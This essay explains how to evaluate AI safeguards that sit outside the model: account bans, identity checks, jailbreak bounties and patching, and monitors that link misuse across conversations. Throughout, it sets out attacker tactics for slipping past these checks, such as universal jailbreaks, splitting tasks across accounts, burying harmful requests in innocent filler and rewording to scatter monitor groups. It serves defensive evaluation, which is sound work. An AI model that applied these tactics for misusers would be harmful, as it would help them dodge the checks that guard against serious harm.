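# Evaluating AI safeguards outside the model: account bans, identity checks and jailbreak patching

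## Which safeguards lie outside the model and why they are tested separately

Safeguards are measures that make it harder to get an AI system's help in doing serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Developers build some safeguards into the model, mainly by training it to refuse. Outside the model, they also ban accounts, verify who their customers are, and repair weaknesses after someone finds them. Evaluating these outer safeguards means estimating how long each one delays an attacker and how much that delay reduces the risk.

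An imagined attacker with no training in biology asks an AI assistant for help with a pathogen, and the assistant refuses. After several days he finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the system that gets past its safeguards. It works on most of the harmful requests he can think of in the subject, which makes it a universal jailbreak, and he gets six answers with it. But a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones, has flagged some of his exchanges, and on the second day the developer closes his account. To open another, he has to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the company verifies a customer's identity or organisation before or during access. He can no longer use his own name, so he spends a week getting someone else's details. He then logs in and pastes the old prompt, but the system refuses, because the developer has patched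 the jailbreak by retraining the classifier on the flagged exchanges. A patch is any change to a classifier, a model or the wider system that a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak.

Time is the natural unit for measuring all of these safeguards. An attacker's evasion cost is the time he must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. The first six answers took him the days he spent finding the jailbreak, and a seventh would add a week to get a new identity and however long it takes to find the next jailbreak. Patching is also measured by the exposure window, which is the time from when attackers can first use a jailbreak until a working patch is in place.

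Attributing a reduction in risk to individual safeguards is hard. The ban alone would have delayed the user by only a week, because his old prompt would still have worked. If he had faced only the patch, he would have run into it on his next login and immediately resumed searching from the same account. An evaluator who watches the whole episode sees a delay of some weeks and cannot tell from it what either measure would do alone.

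### Three types of safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, defines three types of safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop an attacker who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep attackers from reaching the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

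Refusal training and classifiers are system safeguards, while KYC checks are access safeguards. By the same definition, a ban is also an access safeguard, but it relies on a system safeguard because the decision to ban someone usually starts with a classifier flag. Access safeguards can also restrict only part of a system. As OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, for example, it planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first, while other customers got the rest.

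Patching is the clearest example of maintenance, and UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* gives "rapid vulnerability remediation" as its example. Jailbreak bounties, under which a developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, are also maintenance. The reports help the developer find what to patch, but a bounty doesn't block anything by itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both saw bounties as a way to keep safeguards fit for purpose after deployment.

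Classifiers also lie outside the model, and the later of the two UK AISI texts separates "model-level" safeguards such as safety training from system-level ones such as real-time monitors. But a tester who sends a prompt and reads the response is testing the refusal training and the classifiers together. Bans, KYC checks and patches take effect over days and across accounts, so a single exchange reveals very little about them.

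Bans and KYC checks depend on each other. A ban applies to an account, so if opening a new one takes two minutes and a fresh email address, the ban delays an attacker by only two minutes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity verification makes removing a user effective, because he has to beat the verification to return. Defences that track a user's behaviour across many sessions have a similar dependence. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that the provider can tie an attacker's activity to a stable identifier such as an account, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities less convenient. It is therefore reasonable to treat a ban and the check behind it as one safeguard, with one measure of the effort needed to get around it.

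None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and run. UK AISI calls system, access and maintenance safeguards "largely infeasible" for such models. Everything below concerns systems that the developer hosts.

### The developer in the example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, work through a method for measuring such safeguards in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could give meaningful help towards a large-scale harm if its safeguards were off. The developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, because it cannot argue that the assistant is too weak to matter.

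This developer has six safeguards. The last column sorts them by UK AISI's definitions.

| Safeguard | What the hypothetical developer does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the assistant to turn down requests that might aid the harm | System |
| Input and output classifiers | Runs them on every request and answer; blocks and logs harmful ones at once | System |
| KYC checks | Uses an identity service such as login.gov, so that a banned novice has difficulty opening new accounts and is likely to draw suspicion | Access |
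| Bans and reports to the authorities | Suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns, then bans; a human reviews the most egregious cases and reports the user | Access |
| Jailbreak bounty | Pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might spend | Maintenance |
| Patching | Adds known jailbreaks to the training data of the assistant and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours | Maintenance |

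A jailbreak enters the 24-hour cycle when the output classifiers identify it, someone reports it on the internet, or someone submits it to the bounty. The 24 hours therefore start when the developer learns of the jailbreak, which may be long after an attacker first used it. If the classifiers miss a jailbreak and its finder keeps it secret, it can stay unpatched for months, even if the developer updates its models every night.

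It is also a generous set of safeguards by industry standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers offering any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta explicitly excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Anyone who borrows the method should first check how many of the safeguards in the table the real developer has.

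In outline, experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. A red team, people the developer pays or rewards to attack the safeguards in a test, then tries to get the assistant to answer them, using any prompts it likes. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be with no safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester, showing requests answered against hours spent. The developer adjusts the curves for any safeguards it has measured separately, combines them, and extrapolates. The result goes into an uplift model, a calculation of how much risk releasing the system adds, given the effort needed to evade the safeguards.

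### Why a single red-team test measures bans and patches badly

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes red teaming with every safeguard switched on as often impractical. Account bans are a problem because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, testers who keep losing their accounts spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more volatile.

A hypothetical example shows how volatile the results of a combined test can be. If each tester has forty hours, one who loses her account in hour three and needs fifteen hours to get back in loses over a third of her searching time, but she loses only one hour if it happens in hour thirty-nine. Two equally skilled testers can therefore get very different results because of when they lost their accounts, and a red team of ten or twenty people is too small for that luck to average out well. If the developer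 avoids the delay by giving the tester a new login, the test treats the ban as if it caused no delay. The combined test also mixes two skills, since people who are good at jailbreaks aren't necessarily good at getting past identity checks.

The example safety case therefore tests bans separately. In its main evaluation, a red-team test of all safeguards except those measured separately, a tester's account is never closed. Instead, she is told when she would have been banned, and time is added to her score. The amount comes from a ban evaluation, which measures how much effort a banned user needs to regain access. Because the added time hurts her score, she still has a reason to stay below the threshold for a ban, as a real attacker would.

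An evaluator can observe the patching process only when there is a jailbreak to patch. If a red team finds two jailbreaks in a month, the evaluator gets two observations, which are too few for their average to carry much weight.

The other problem is that the test is biased against patching. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for every request in one afternoon, before the nightly update, and patching then appears to have had no effect. According to Clymer and colleagues, a real attacker can use only a few answers a day because he spends the rest of his time on other parts of the attempt, so the patch would have cut him off after those few. They address the bias by running patches sooner in the test, and the shortage of observations by making extra variants of each jailbreak found.

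Jailbreaks are much scarcer at some developers than at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of the two that tested four frontier models. Combining simple, publicly known tricks produced dozens of universal jailbreaks or more in two of the models. A red team testing models like those would trigger patches constantly, so observations would no longer be scarce, but the bias would remain.

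UK AISI has already tested safeguards in parts. When it probed OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company selectively disabled certain mitigations and enforcement so that the testers could examine individual components.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. It says that separate tests find weaknesses earlier and locate them more precisely, while combined tests can expose vulnerabilities that arise between components that each work correctly in isolation. Bans and patches could easily have such a gap. For example, an attacker might search for a jailbreak on a throwaway account and save a clean account for the questions he cares about. The ban evaluation would correctly measure how hard accounts are to replace, and the main evaluation would correctly measure how long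 the search takes. Adding the two would overstate the difficulty for this attacker, because he loses only an account he had planned to lose. The main evaluation tests refusals and classifiers together, which protects against some of these errors, but it can't detect interactions with safeguards the evaluator removed.

### What to settle before measuring

How hard a safeguard is to evade depends on who the attacker is and what they want. The first of the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles* is therefore to state what the safeguards must achieve, ideally along with the threat actors and the assumptions.

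Clymer and colleagues choose a novice "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The budget matters more for outer safeguards than for refusals, because the actor can use it to buy identities and accounts, as well as jailbreaks on black markets. An evasion cost measured for this person can't be used to estimate the cost for a criminal group that already trades in stolen documents.

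In the uplift model, something counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the large-scale harm. Two weeks is long enough for a developer to notice an account, ban it and ship a dozen nightly updates. If an attacker could succeed over a weekend, most of the outer safeguards would not have time to take effect. The uplift model depends on the assumption that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks, so an evaluator has to defend it for the harm in question.

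Threat experts next specify the path to harm. They narrow a broad category, such as offensive cyber operations, to something specific, such as writing a computer virus, until they can list the requests an attacker would make. When there are very many paths, Clymer and colleagues suggest picking tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent uses. If users cannot jailbreak the system for those tasks, they probably cannot do it for the rest of the category.

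The credit for patching depends on two numbers from this work: how many answered requests the whole attempt needs, and how many the attacker can use per day. In the example, the daily figure is three, which assumes a novice who asks something, tries it, and only then knows what to ask next. That seems plausible for laboratory work, but less so for someone who can write out all his questions in advance, collect every answer on the first evening, and read them over the next two months. A 24-hour patch is far too slow to stop him, so the daily figure needs an argument specific to the path to harm.

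### One answer or months of guidance

Suppose a path to harm needs 90 answers and the attacker can use three a day. If every jailbreak stays open for one day, each is worth three answers to him and he needs 30 jailbreaks. If each stays open for ten days, he needs three. In general the number of jailbreaks is

requests needed ÷ (useful requests per day × exposure window in days)

rounded up, and never less than one. The numbers are illustrative, and the sum flatters patching a little. It takes for granted that each patch really works and that the last jailbreak is no help in finding the next.

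If an attacker needs only one answer from the model, one jailbreak is enough, whether the developer patches it in an hour or a year, and a ban comes too late. The relevant quantity is the time to the first success, which the main evaluation measures without separate tests of bans and patches. Patching still has some value because it stops the second person who tries the same jailbreak, but it doesn't protect against the first attacker.

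Davies makes the same distinction in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with frontier developers. He describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that lets users carry out harmful processes needing many interactions, and contrasts it with getting a model to say something toxic once. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly than most, as a function that turns any question into a prompt which gets the answer an unrestricted system would give. The function must be automatic or trivial for a human to carry out. A user would need something like that to get months of guidance from a model. A red team rewarded only for universal jailbreaks may never look for the narrow trick that could be enough to get a single answer.

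Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and leave harms that unfold quickly as an open question. This gap matters in practice, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

### Which way an estimate should err

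No test will measure these quantities exactly, so the evaluator chooses which direction to err in. A conservative bound is an estimate chosen so that any error overstates risk and understates the safeguard's effectiveness. Whether that means a high or low number depends on the quantity.

For bans, a conservative estimate uses a low figure for the time attackers need to regain access. If some testers regained access in three hours and others took four days, the estimate should add about three hours for each ban. If real attackers find it harder to return, the true risk will be lower than estimated.

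For patches, a conservative estimate uses a long window, on the assumption that the developer discovers the jailbreak late. Suppose a bounty report arrives on a Tuesday and the patch ships on Wednesday, so the developer's log shows a one-day window. If the jailbreak had been on a forum since Monday of the previous week, attackers had nine days to use it, and the window should start with the post. In the 90-answer example, lengthening the window from one day to nine cuts the number of jailbreaks an attacker needs from 30 to four, so starting the window with the report would greatly overstate the benefit of patching.

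The choice of testers follows the same rule. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give evaluation teams at least the resources they expect adversaries to have. In the example safety case, the testers are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. They may also start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker could not do if he needed the answers in a particular order. However, Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

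A change to a test can favour the developer even when it is described as conservative. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues patch after every three answered requests in the test, which is sooner than the nightly cycle in deployment. They call this conservative because experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. However, patching sooner makes the safeguard look stronger. This is harmless if the experts are right, but if a novice could use ten answers a day, the test cuts him off too early and the error favours the developer. The conservative choice is a high daily figure, and Clymer and colleagues say elsewhere that it should be an upper bound across the whole path to harm.

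## Measuring whether misusing accounts are detected and banned

Banning a misuser takes five steps. A classifier flags a request, the developer's systems link that flag to others from the same account, people or software review the account and decide what to do, and the developer cuts off access. If any step fails, the misuser keeps the account, so a good classifier does not guarantee that misusers get banned.

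The table follows 100 misusing accounts through the steps, with made-up numbers.

| Step | How it can fail | What to measure | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging the request | The classifier takes a jailbroken exchange for a harmless one | Share of harmful requests flagged, for each method of attack | 80 |
| Joining flags to an account | Flags stay with separate conversations, or expire before the next one arrives | Share of flags that reach the right account's record | 74 |
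| Review | The case sits in a queue | Share of cases reviewed, and the waiting time | 60 |
| Decision | The reviewer believes a cover story | Share of reviewed misusers that the developer decides to ban | 55 |
| Ending access | An open session or a key used by a program keeps working | Whether the model still answers, and for how long | 52 |

This developer bans 52 of the 100. The classifier misses the most accounts, but 14 are lost in the review queue, and a more sensitive classifier would lengthen that queue. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is harder to exploit than automated monitoring in ambiguous cases, but slow and difficult to scale. An evaluator who knows only the final figure of 52 cannot tell the developer whether to retrain the classifier or hire reviewers.

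To check whether a ban works, a tester needs to send a request from the banned account and see whether the model answers it. A successful login doesn't show that the ban failed, because people on Anthropic's consumer plans whose accounts were banned for policy violations can still log in to export their data, according to the company's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*.

### What to count

The main measure is the share of misusing accounts that the developer bans during the test period. The denominator has to include misusing accounts that no classifier flagged. A developer can't count how many of its real customers' accounts fall into that group, which is the main reason for planting test accounts.

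A ban may come too late to prevent harm, so the evaluator also counts the harmful answers each account obtained before it was banned. If a path to harm needs 90 answers, a ban after the 90th doesn't block that path, yet it still counts as a success in the headline figure. The evaluator can also add up the helpfulness grades of these answers, using the same grades as the main evaluation.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that monitors can be good at recognising misuse but poor at flagging it at the right time. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, and in the harmful ones they marked a window from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. Some of the attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. By the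 usual measure, the monitors that judged what the agent was doing did well on these attacks, rating a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But all 17 monitor set-ups the researchers tried were poor at placing the first flag in the window.

In that scoring, a flag before the first harmful step counts as a miss, just like a late one. For bans, it is better to report premature and late ones separately. A late ban fails to stop the attacker, while a premature ban stops him before the developer has good grounds for it, and the same rule would probably ban innocent customers too.

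Time to ban should be measured from the first harmful request that the model answered. The developer's log will often start at the first flag, which may be weeks later. How quickly an account must be banned depends on the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes an intruder who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A review team that clears its queue every morning would be too slow to stop that intruder, though it might be fast enough for a novice who needs two months in a laboratory.

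Average time to ban is easy to misread because it leaves out accounts that the developer never bans. If the developer misses the accounts it would have been slowest to ban, the average improves. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the full length of each missed attack as its detection time. An evaluator of bans can similarly use the length of the test as the time to ban for each account that the developer misses.

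Finally, the evaluator has to count wrongful bans, since any developer could catch every misuser by banning everyone. Successful appeals are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, because many innocent people will leave without appealing and some guilty ones will appeal with a convincing story. It is better to have a second team re-examine a random sample of bans without seeing the first team's reasoning. The evaluator can also plant accounts that behave innocently, which is the only one of the three methods where the evaluator knows in advance that any ban is wrong.

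### Why flags on one account are not independent

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of an attacker's harmful requests and the developer bans an account at its third flag. The attacker sends 60 requests. If each request has its own independent 10% chance of a flag, the probability of at least three flags is

1 − 0.9⁶⁰ − (60 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁹) − (1,770 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵⁸) ≈ 0.95

The subtracted terms are the chances of no flags (0.2%), exactly one (1.2%) and exactly two (3.9%). The 1,770 is the number of ways to pick two requests out of 60.

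The developer still bans 95% of attackers even though the classifier misses nine requests in ten. But if 30% of attackers use a method that the classifier never flags, they will never be banned, no matter how many requests they send. The other 70% still have a 95% chance of being banned, so the overall share banned falls to 0.7 × 0.95, or about 66%. Lowering the threshold to a single flag would raise that share only to 70%.

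The second situation is much closer to real life, because attackers reuse what works. A person with a universal jailbreak uses it in every request, and if the classifier misses the first request, it will probably miss the sixtieth for the same reason. The attacker may also have tried several methods and kept the one that never got him blocked. The classifier then has closer to one chance to catch him than 60. An unflagged method also gives the patching process no examples to work from, so bans and patching can fail together.

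Pooling test requests from all attackers hides the problem. If the classifier never flags 30% of attackers and flags about 14% of requests from the rest, the pooled rate is still 10%. The share banned is about 70%, but anyone who puts the pooled 10% into the formula will report 95%. The evaluator therefore has to report bans per account, separately for each method of attack, and ask how many real attackers would use the methods that go undetected.

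Even where the flags are independent, the 95% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker can collect answers before the third flag. At a 10% flag rate, that flag comes on average at the 30th request. If the assistant answers every request the classifier does not flag, the attacker has 27 answers by then, nearly a third of what he needs on the 90-answer path.

False flags also cluster, mostly on people such as toxicology lecturers and security consultants, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. If false flags fell at random, with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each request, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have about an 8% chance of reaching three flags. Because they cluster, most customers are at almost no risk, while a few are nearly certain to be banned. An evaluator who plants innocent accounts should imitate those few.

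### Testing the chain with planted accounts

In their main evaluation, Clymer and colleagues never close a tester's account. The evaluation shows whether a motivated attacker can stay below the threshold for a ban, but not what happens after the attacker crosses it. For example, the case may wait nine days in a queue, or a reviewer may believe the attacker is a student. To measure what happens after that point, the evaluator needs accounts in the live system that the developer treats like any other.

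The test accounts have to look ordinary, so someone outside the enforcement team should open them with normal payment methods and internet connections, and use some of them innocently for weeks before misusing them. The accounts must also be subject to real bans. UK AISI's 2026 study of an automated attack triggered a very large number of flags, but its accounts were exempt from bans, so it did not measure how bans would have affected the attack.

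Each account then follows the behaviour of the assumed novice. Some should ask for everything in one evening, as an impatient novice would. Some should use a jailbreak bought or copied from elsewhere, and the test should include several different jailbreaks, for the reason given by the 66% example. Others should stop for a while after a warning. During the test, the developer should keep the testers' requests out of the classifier's training data, except where the normal patching process would pick them up. Otherwise the classifier will learn the testers' habits, and the catch rate will no longer apply to anyone else.

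Planted accounts that spread their requests over a long period matter most, but they are the easiest to leave out because they make the test long. Suppose the developer's system resets each account's flag count at the end of the month. An attacker who sends ten requests a month for six months, with a 10% flag rate, has a 7% chance of reaching three flags in any one month. His chance of a ban over all six months is about 35%, compared with 95% if he sends all 60 requests in a single month. A two-week test would not reveal this difference. If the assumed attempt lasts two months, some of the planted accounts should run for that long.

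Attackers can also hide harmful requests among innocent ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which assumes a stable identifier for each user, first tested a monitor that looks at a user's most recent requests. The monitor worked when half the requests were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough innocent requests to push the harmful ones out of view. Planted accounts should therefore vary in how many innocent requests, such as those for homework help or recipes, they send between harmful ones.

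The same test should also cover innocent accounts, including some that ask a harmful question, get a refusal and drop the subject. Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request, as a control for their monitors. If a monitor reacts as strongly to refused requests as to answered ones, it is not measuring harm done. A developer may still want to ban people for repeated attempts, but it should know whether its monitor is detecting attempts or harm done.

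Reviewers should not know which accounts are planted. If they know, they will probably look harder at those accounts or get to them sooner, and the evaluator won't be measuring their usual performance. This differs from the red team and blue team exercises that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which one group attacks while another defends and monitors, because here the defenders just do their ordinary work. One person outside the review team needs the full list, so that she can stop a report to the police about a tester, or end the test of any account that starts collecting seriously dangerous answers. Afterwards the evaluator can ask the reviewers to guess which accounts were planted. If they do much better than chance, the accounts looked artificial and the measured catch rate is likely too high.

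Planted accounts are expensive, so there won't be many, and the results should be interpreted cautiously. Even if the developer bans all 20 planted accounts, the true catch rate could be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure assumes 20 independent trials, but 20 accounts that use the same jailbreak are closer to a single trial.

### Misuse spread over several conversations or accounts

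A classifier that reads one exchange at a time has little to flag if an attacker splits a project into harmless-looking pieces. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that judging all of an account's activity together helps a good deal.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced their failed monitor with one that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and has a language model judge them as a set. When the larger of the two models they tried saw only single requests, it rated a harmful request above a harmless one 71% of the time. With the stored history, it ranked harmful users above harmless ones 86% of the time. A smaller model, specially trained for the task, improved only from 76% to 79%. Innocent filler still made detection worse, and enough of it significantly increased false alarms for every classifier they tested.

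The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a running inventory, for each user, of the components of a known harmful project that the assistant has supplied across sessions. Duplicates and innocent sessions add nothing to the inventory, and nothing is removed from it. Across 336 test scenarios, judging each session alone caught 44.6% of the misuse, while the inventory caught 75.0%. The published scores imply that about 95% of the inventory's alarms were correct, compared with 96.2% for single sessions, so the share of false alarms was only slightly higher.

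The researchers also tested a detector that passes only the 20 most suspicious messages to a model. It caught 72.0%, nearly as many. But in an experiment where they flooded an attacker's history with 25 copies of one session, this detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, while the inventory's fell from 73% to 66%. An evaluator who tested only attackers making no effort to hide could easily miss this difference.

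The detector can recognise a harmful project only if experts have listed its components in advance, and Isak and Dressman generated attacks for only two kinds of harm. They also assume that the attacker keeps one user ID and does not adapt, which is more doubtful when the attacker has just lost an account.

In the earlier example, an attacker who splits his 60 requests evenly among six accounts has about a 35% chance of having any of them banned. If the developer links the six accounts and counts their flags together, the chance of reaching three flags is 95% again. Linking doesn't help catch the 30% of attackers whose method is never flagged, because their accounts have no flags to count.

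Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to multiply than user IDs, such as payment cards, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses. Each of these can also link unrelated people. Thousands of students at a university may share a few IP addresses, so banning everyone behind an address because of one misuser would ban many people who did nothing wrong. When credentials are stolen, a thief's requests are mixed with those of a real customer who has passed every check. In one case in the September threat report, criminals stole a victim's API keys, the codes that let its programs use an AI service, and used one of them to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

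Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that links requests by their content, so it doesn't need to know who sent them. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads the related exchanges together. The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks, each divided among many accounts, hidden in a stream with 100 times as many innocent conversations as harmful ones. It caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing at least one request in 1.47% of innocent conversations. A standard monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55%.

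With only ten times as many innocent conversations, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, so heavier background traffic makes the task harder. A large developer's traffic presumably contains a far smaller share of attacks than either test, and it is unclear how much of the monitor's advantage would remain. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 innocent ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 innocent conversations. That may be tolerable if the monitor only refuses requests, but it is far too many for automatic bans.

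The monitor also refuses requests rather than closing accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack as caught when the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so most of the attacker's accounts could stay open even when an attack counts as caught. To measure what linking adds to bans, an evaluator would plant groups of accounts, some sharing a card or device and others sharing only a method, and record how many more in each group the developer closes after finding the first. Groups of unrelated innocent accounts on a shared network would show how often linking leads to wrongful bans.

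The most encouraging result came from their red team, six people who attacked the monitor over two months using 1,159 user IDs and with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, even for ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompts under new IDs. Reusing prompts makes flags on one account dependent on one another, and it also makes separate accounts look alike. However, the testers found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack among several groups and delay its review. The researchers revised the monitor in response, but they acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

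### Published ban counts and threat reports

Developers' published figures come from real misuse, unlike results from planted accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year. Its older reports gave 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025).

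Bans thus rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or the company may have had many more customers. The rise could also reflect enforcement that has little to do with dangerous requests. The company's two 2025 editions listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for enforcement, whereas the 2026 editions add breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have been banned only because they were opened in an unsupported region.

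A more serious problem is that published ban counts leave out the misusers nobody noticed, so they can't show what share was caught. A developer that bans 1,000 dangerous users may have caught nearly all of them or only one in a hundred. If the count then doubles, either the number of misusers or the share caught may have doubled. Measuring that share requires a separate test.

Appeals are a weak measure of wrongful bans, for similar reasons. The company reversed about 11% of the appeals it counted in the first half of 2026. For the previous half-year, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects such disclosures, lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. The increase might come from more mistaken bans or from more lenient reviewers. Reversals were only 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but appeals equalled just 3.5% of bans. If people who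 didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans, rather than the 42,000 that were reversed. The real number is probably well below 1.2 million, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the published figures don't show where it falls between the two.

Counts are more useful when the developer divides them by type of harm and by how it found each case. Anthropic does this for child safety. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Most of the detections therefore concerned material someone had already identified. A similar breakdown of bans for biological or cyber misuse would separate the accounts that matter to a safety case from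 the millions of other banned accounts.

Threat reports give details that counts leave out. The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from surveillance to biological misuse. Its most elaborate cyber case concerns an espionage operator whom the company links to the Russian state. He targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, including software agents that rebuilt his malware whenever a security product detected it. Cases like this are useful for designing planted accounts, because they show how real attackers divide their work and respond when blocked. The criminals were also able to use one stolen key for three weeks, which shows that bans do not always come within a day.

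As evidence of how well bans work, though, the report is unavoidably biased because it includes only cases that the company found. Anthropic also describes these cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so their number and mix can't represent misuse in general. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had preferred cheaper models or had used the strong ones without being noticed. Planted accounts on those models would help rule out the last possibility.

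## Measuring the cost of returning after a ban

A ban stops a misuser only until he regains equivalent access, meaning the same model with the same capabilities and enough requests to continue what he was doing. The value of a ban is therefore the time and money it takes him to get back, which depends largely on know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Some ways of returning after a ban don't restore equivalent access. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, OpenAI temporarily suspends personal accounts over requests for child sexual abuse material, but the suspensions don't apply to business workspaces, and people can use ChatGPT without signing in. An evaluator should check which model each route offers and how many requests it allows. Someone who still has a seat in a business workspace may have lost very little, while a signed-out visitor who gets a weaker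 model has not really regained access.

Evaluators should record an attacker's hours of effort separately from his days of waiting. Suppose he fills in an application in 20 minutes and an identity service takes three days to approve it. The ban sets him back three days if he can't continue without the model's next answer, but only 20 minutes if he can spend the wait on other parts of the attempt. The cautious estimate is 20 minutes, unless threat experts can show that his work would stop.

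### What each level of checking adds

| Check | What a banned user must replace | What limits repeated returns | Burden on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | An address | Almost nothing | Very small |
| Phone number | A number with no link to a banned account | The price and supply of numbers | Small, except for people who share a phone or have none |
| Payment card | A card with no link to a banned account | The number of cards he can use, and any limit on accounts per card | Shuts out people without a suitable card |
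| Identity document | His identity, since the developer has a record of the real one | The supply of other identities, and the risk of prosecution | They hand over sensitive documents, and some fail the check by mistake |
| Vetted organisation | His standing with an approved organisation | The number of such organisations, and a human reviewer | Paperwork and delay; independent researchers may not qualify |

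Identity checks make it harder to return after a ban only if the developer compares new customers with the people it has banned. An identity service may confirm that a passport is genuine and belongs to the person holding it. But if nobody looks for that person in a list of banned customers, he can return under his own name in a few minutes. An evaluator can easily test this by having a banned tester apply again with the same details.

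Developers can also limit how many accounts share a card or device. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI introduced such a limit for paid accounts in early November 2026. The limit makes it harder to run many accounts at once, but it may do little against someone who opens them one at a time, unless closed accounts still count towards it.

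Identity checks make two kinds of error: false acceptances, which let a banned person in under another identity, and false rejections, which turn away an honest customer. Suppose, for illustration, that a check wrongly accepts one attempt in ten and that each attempt takes two hours. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs ten on average, or 20 hours, but one attacker in ten gets in on the first attempt, after two hours. If the same check wrongly rejects 2% of honest customers, it turns away 20,000 of every million who apply.

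The false acceptance rate has to be measured on people trying to deceive the check, because a rate measured on ordinary applicants is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Attempts also may not be independent. After a failed attempt, the service might check later ones more closely, or the attacker might learn what to change.

Most developers offer several ways to get an account, and an attacker will look for the easiest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Anthropic strengthened verification for all three, but its announcement gives no figure for how much harder this made opening an account. A ban evaluation that covers only the main sign-up page would miss such routes and overstate how hard it is to return.

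### Running a ban evaluation

In the example safety case, Clymer and colleagues measure the cost of returning after a ban by having a separate red team try to get past the KYC checks. They describe the test only briefly, so an evaluator has to fill in some details. A full version could run as follows.

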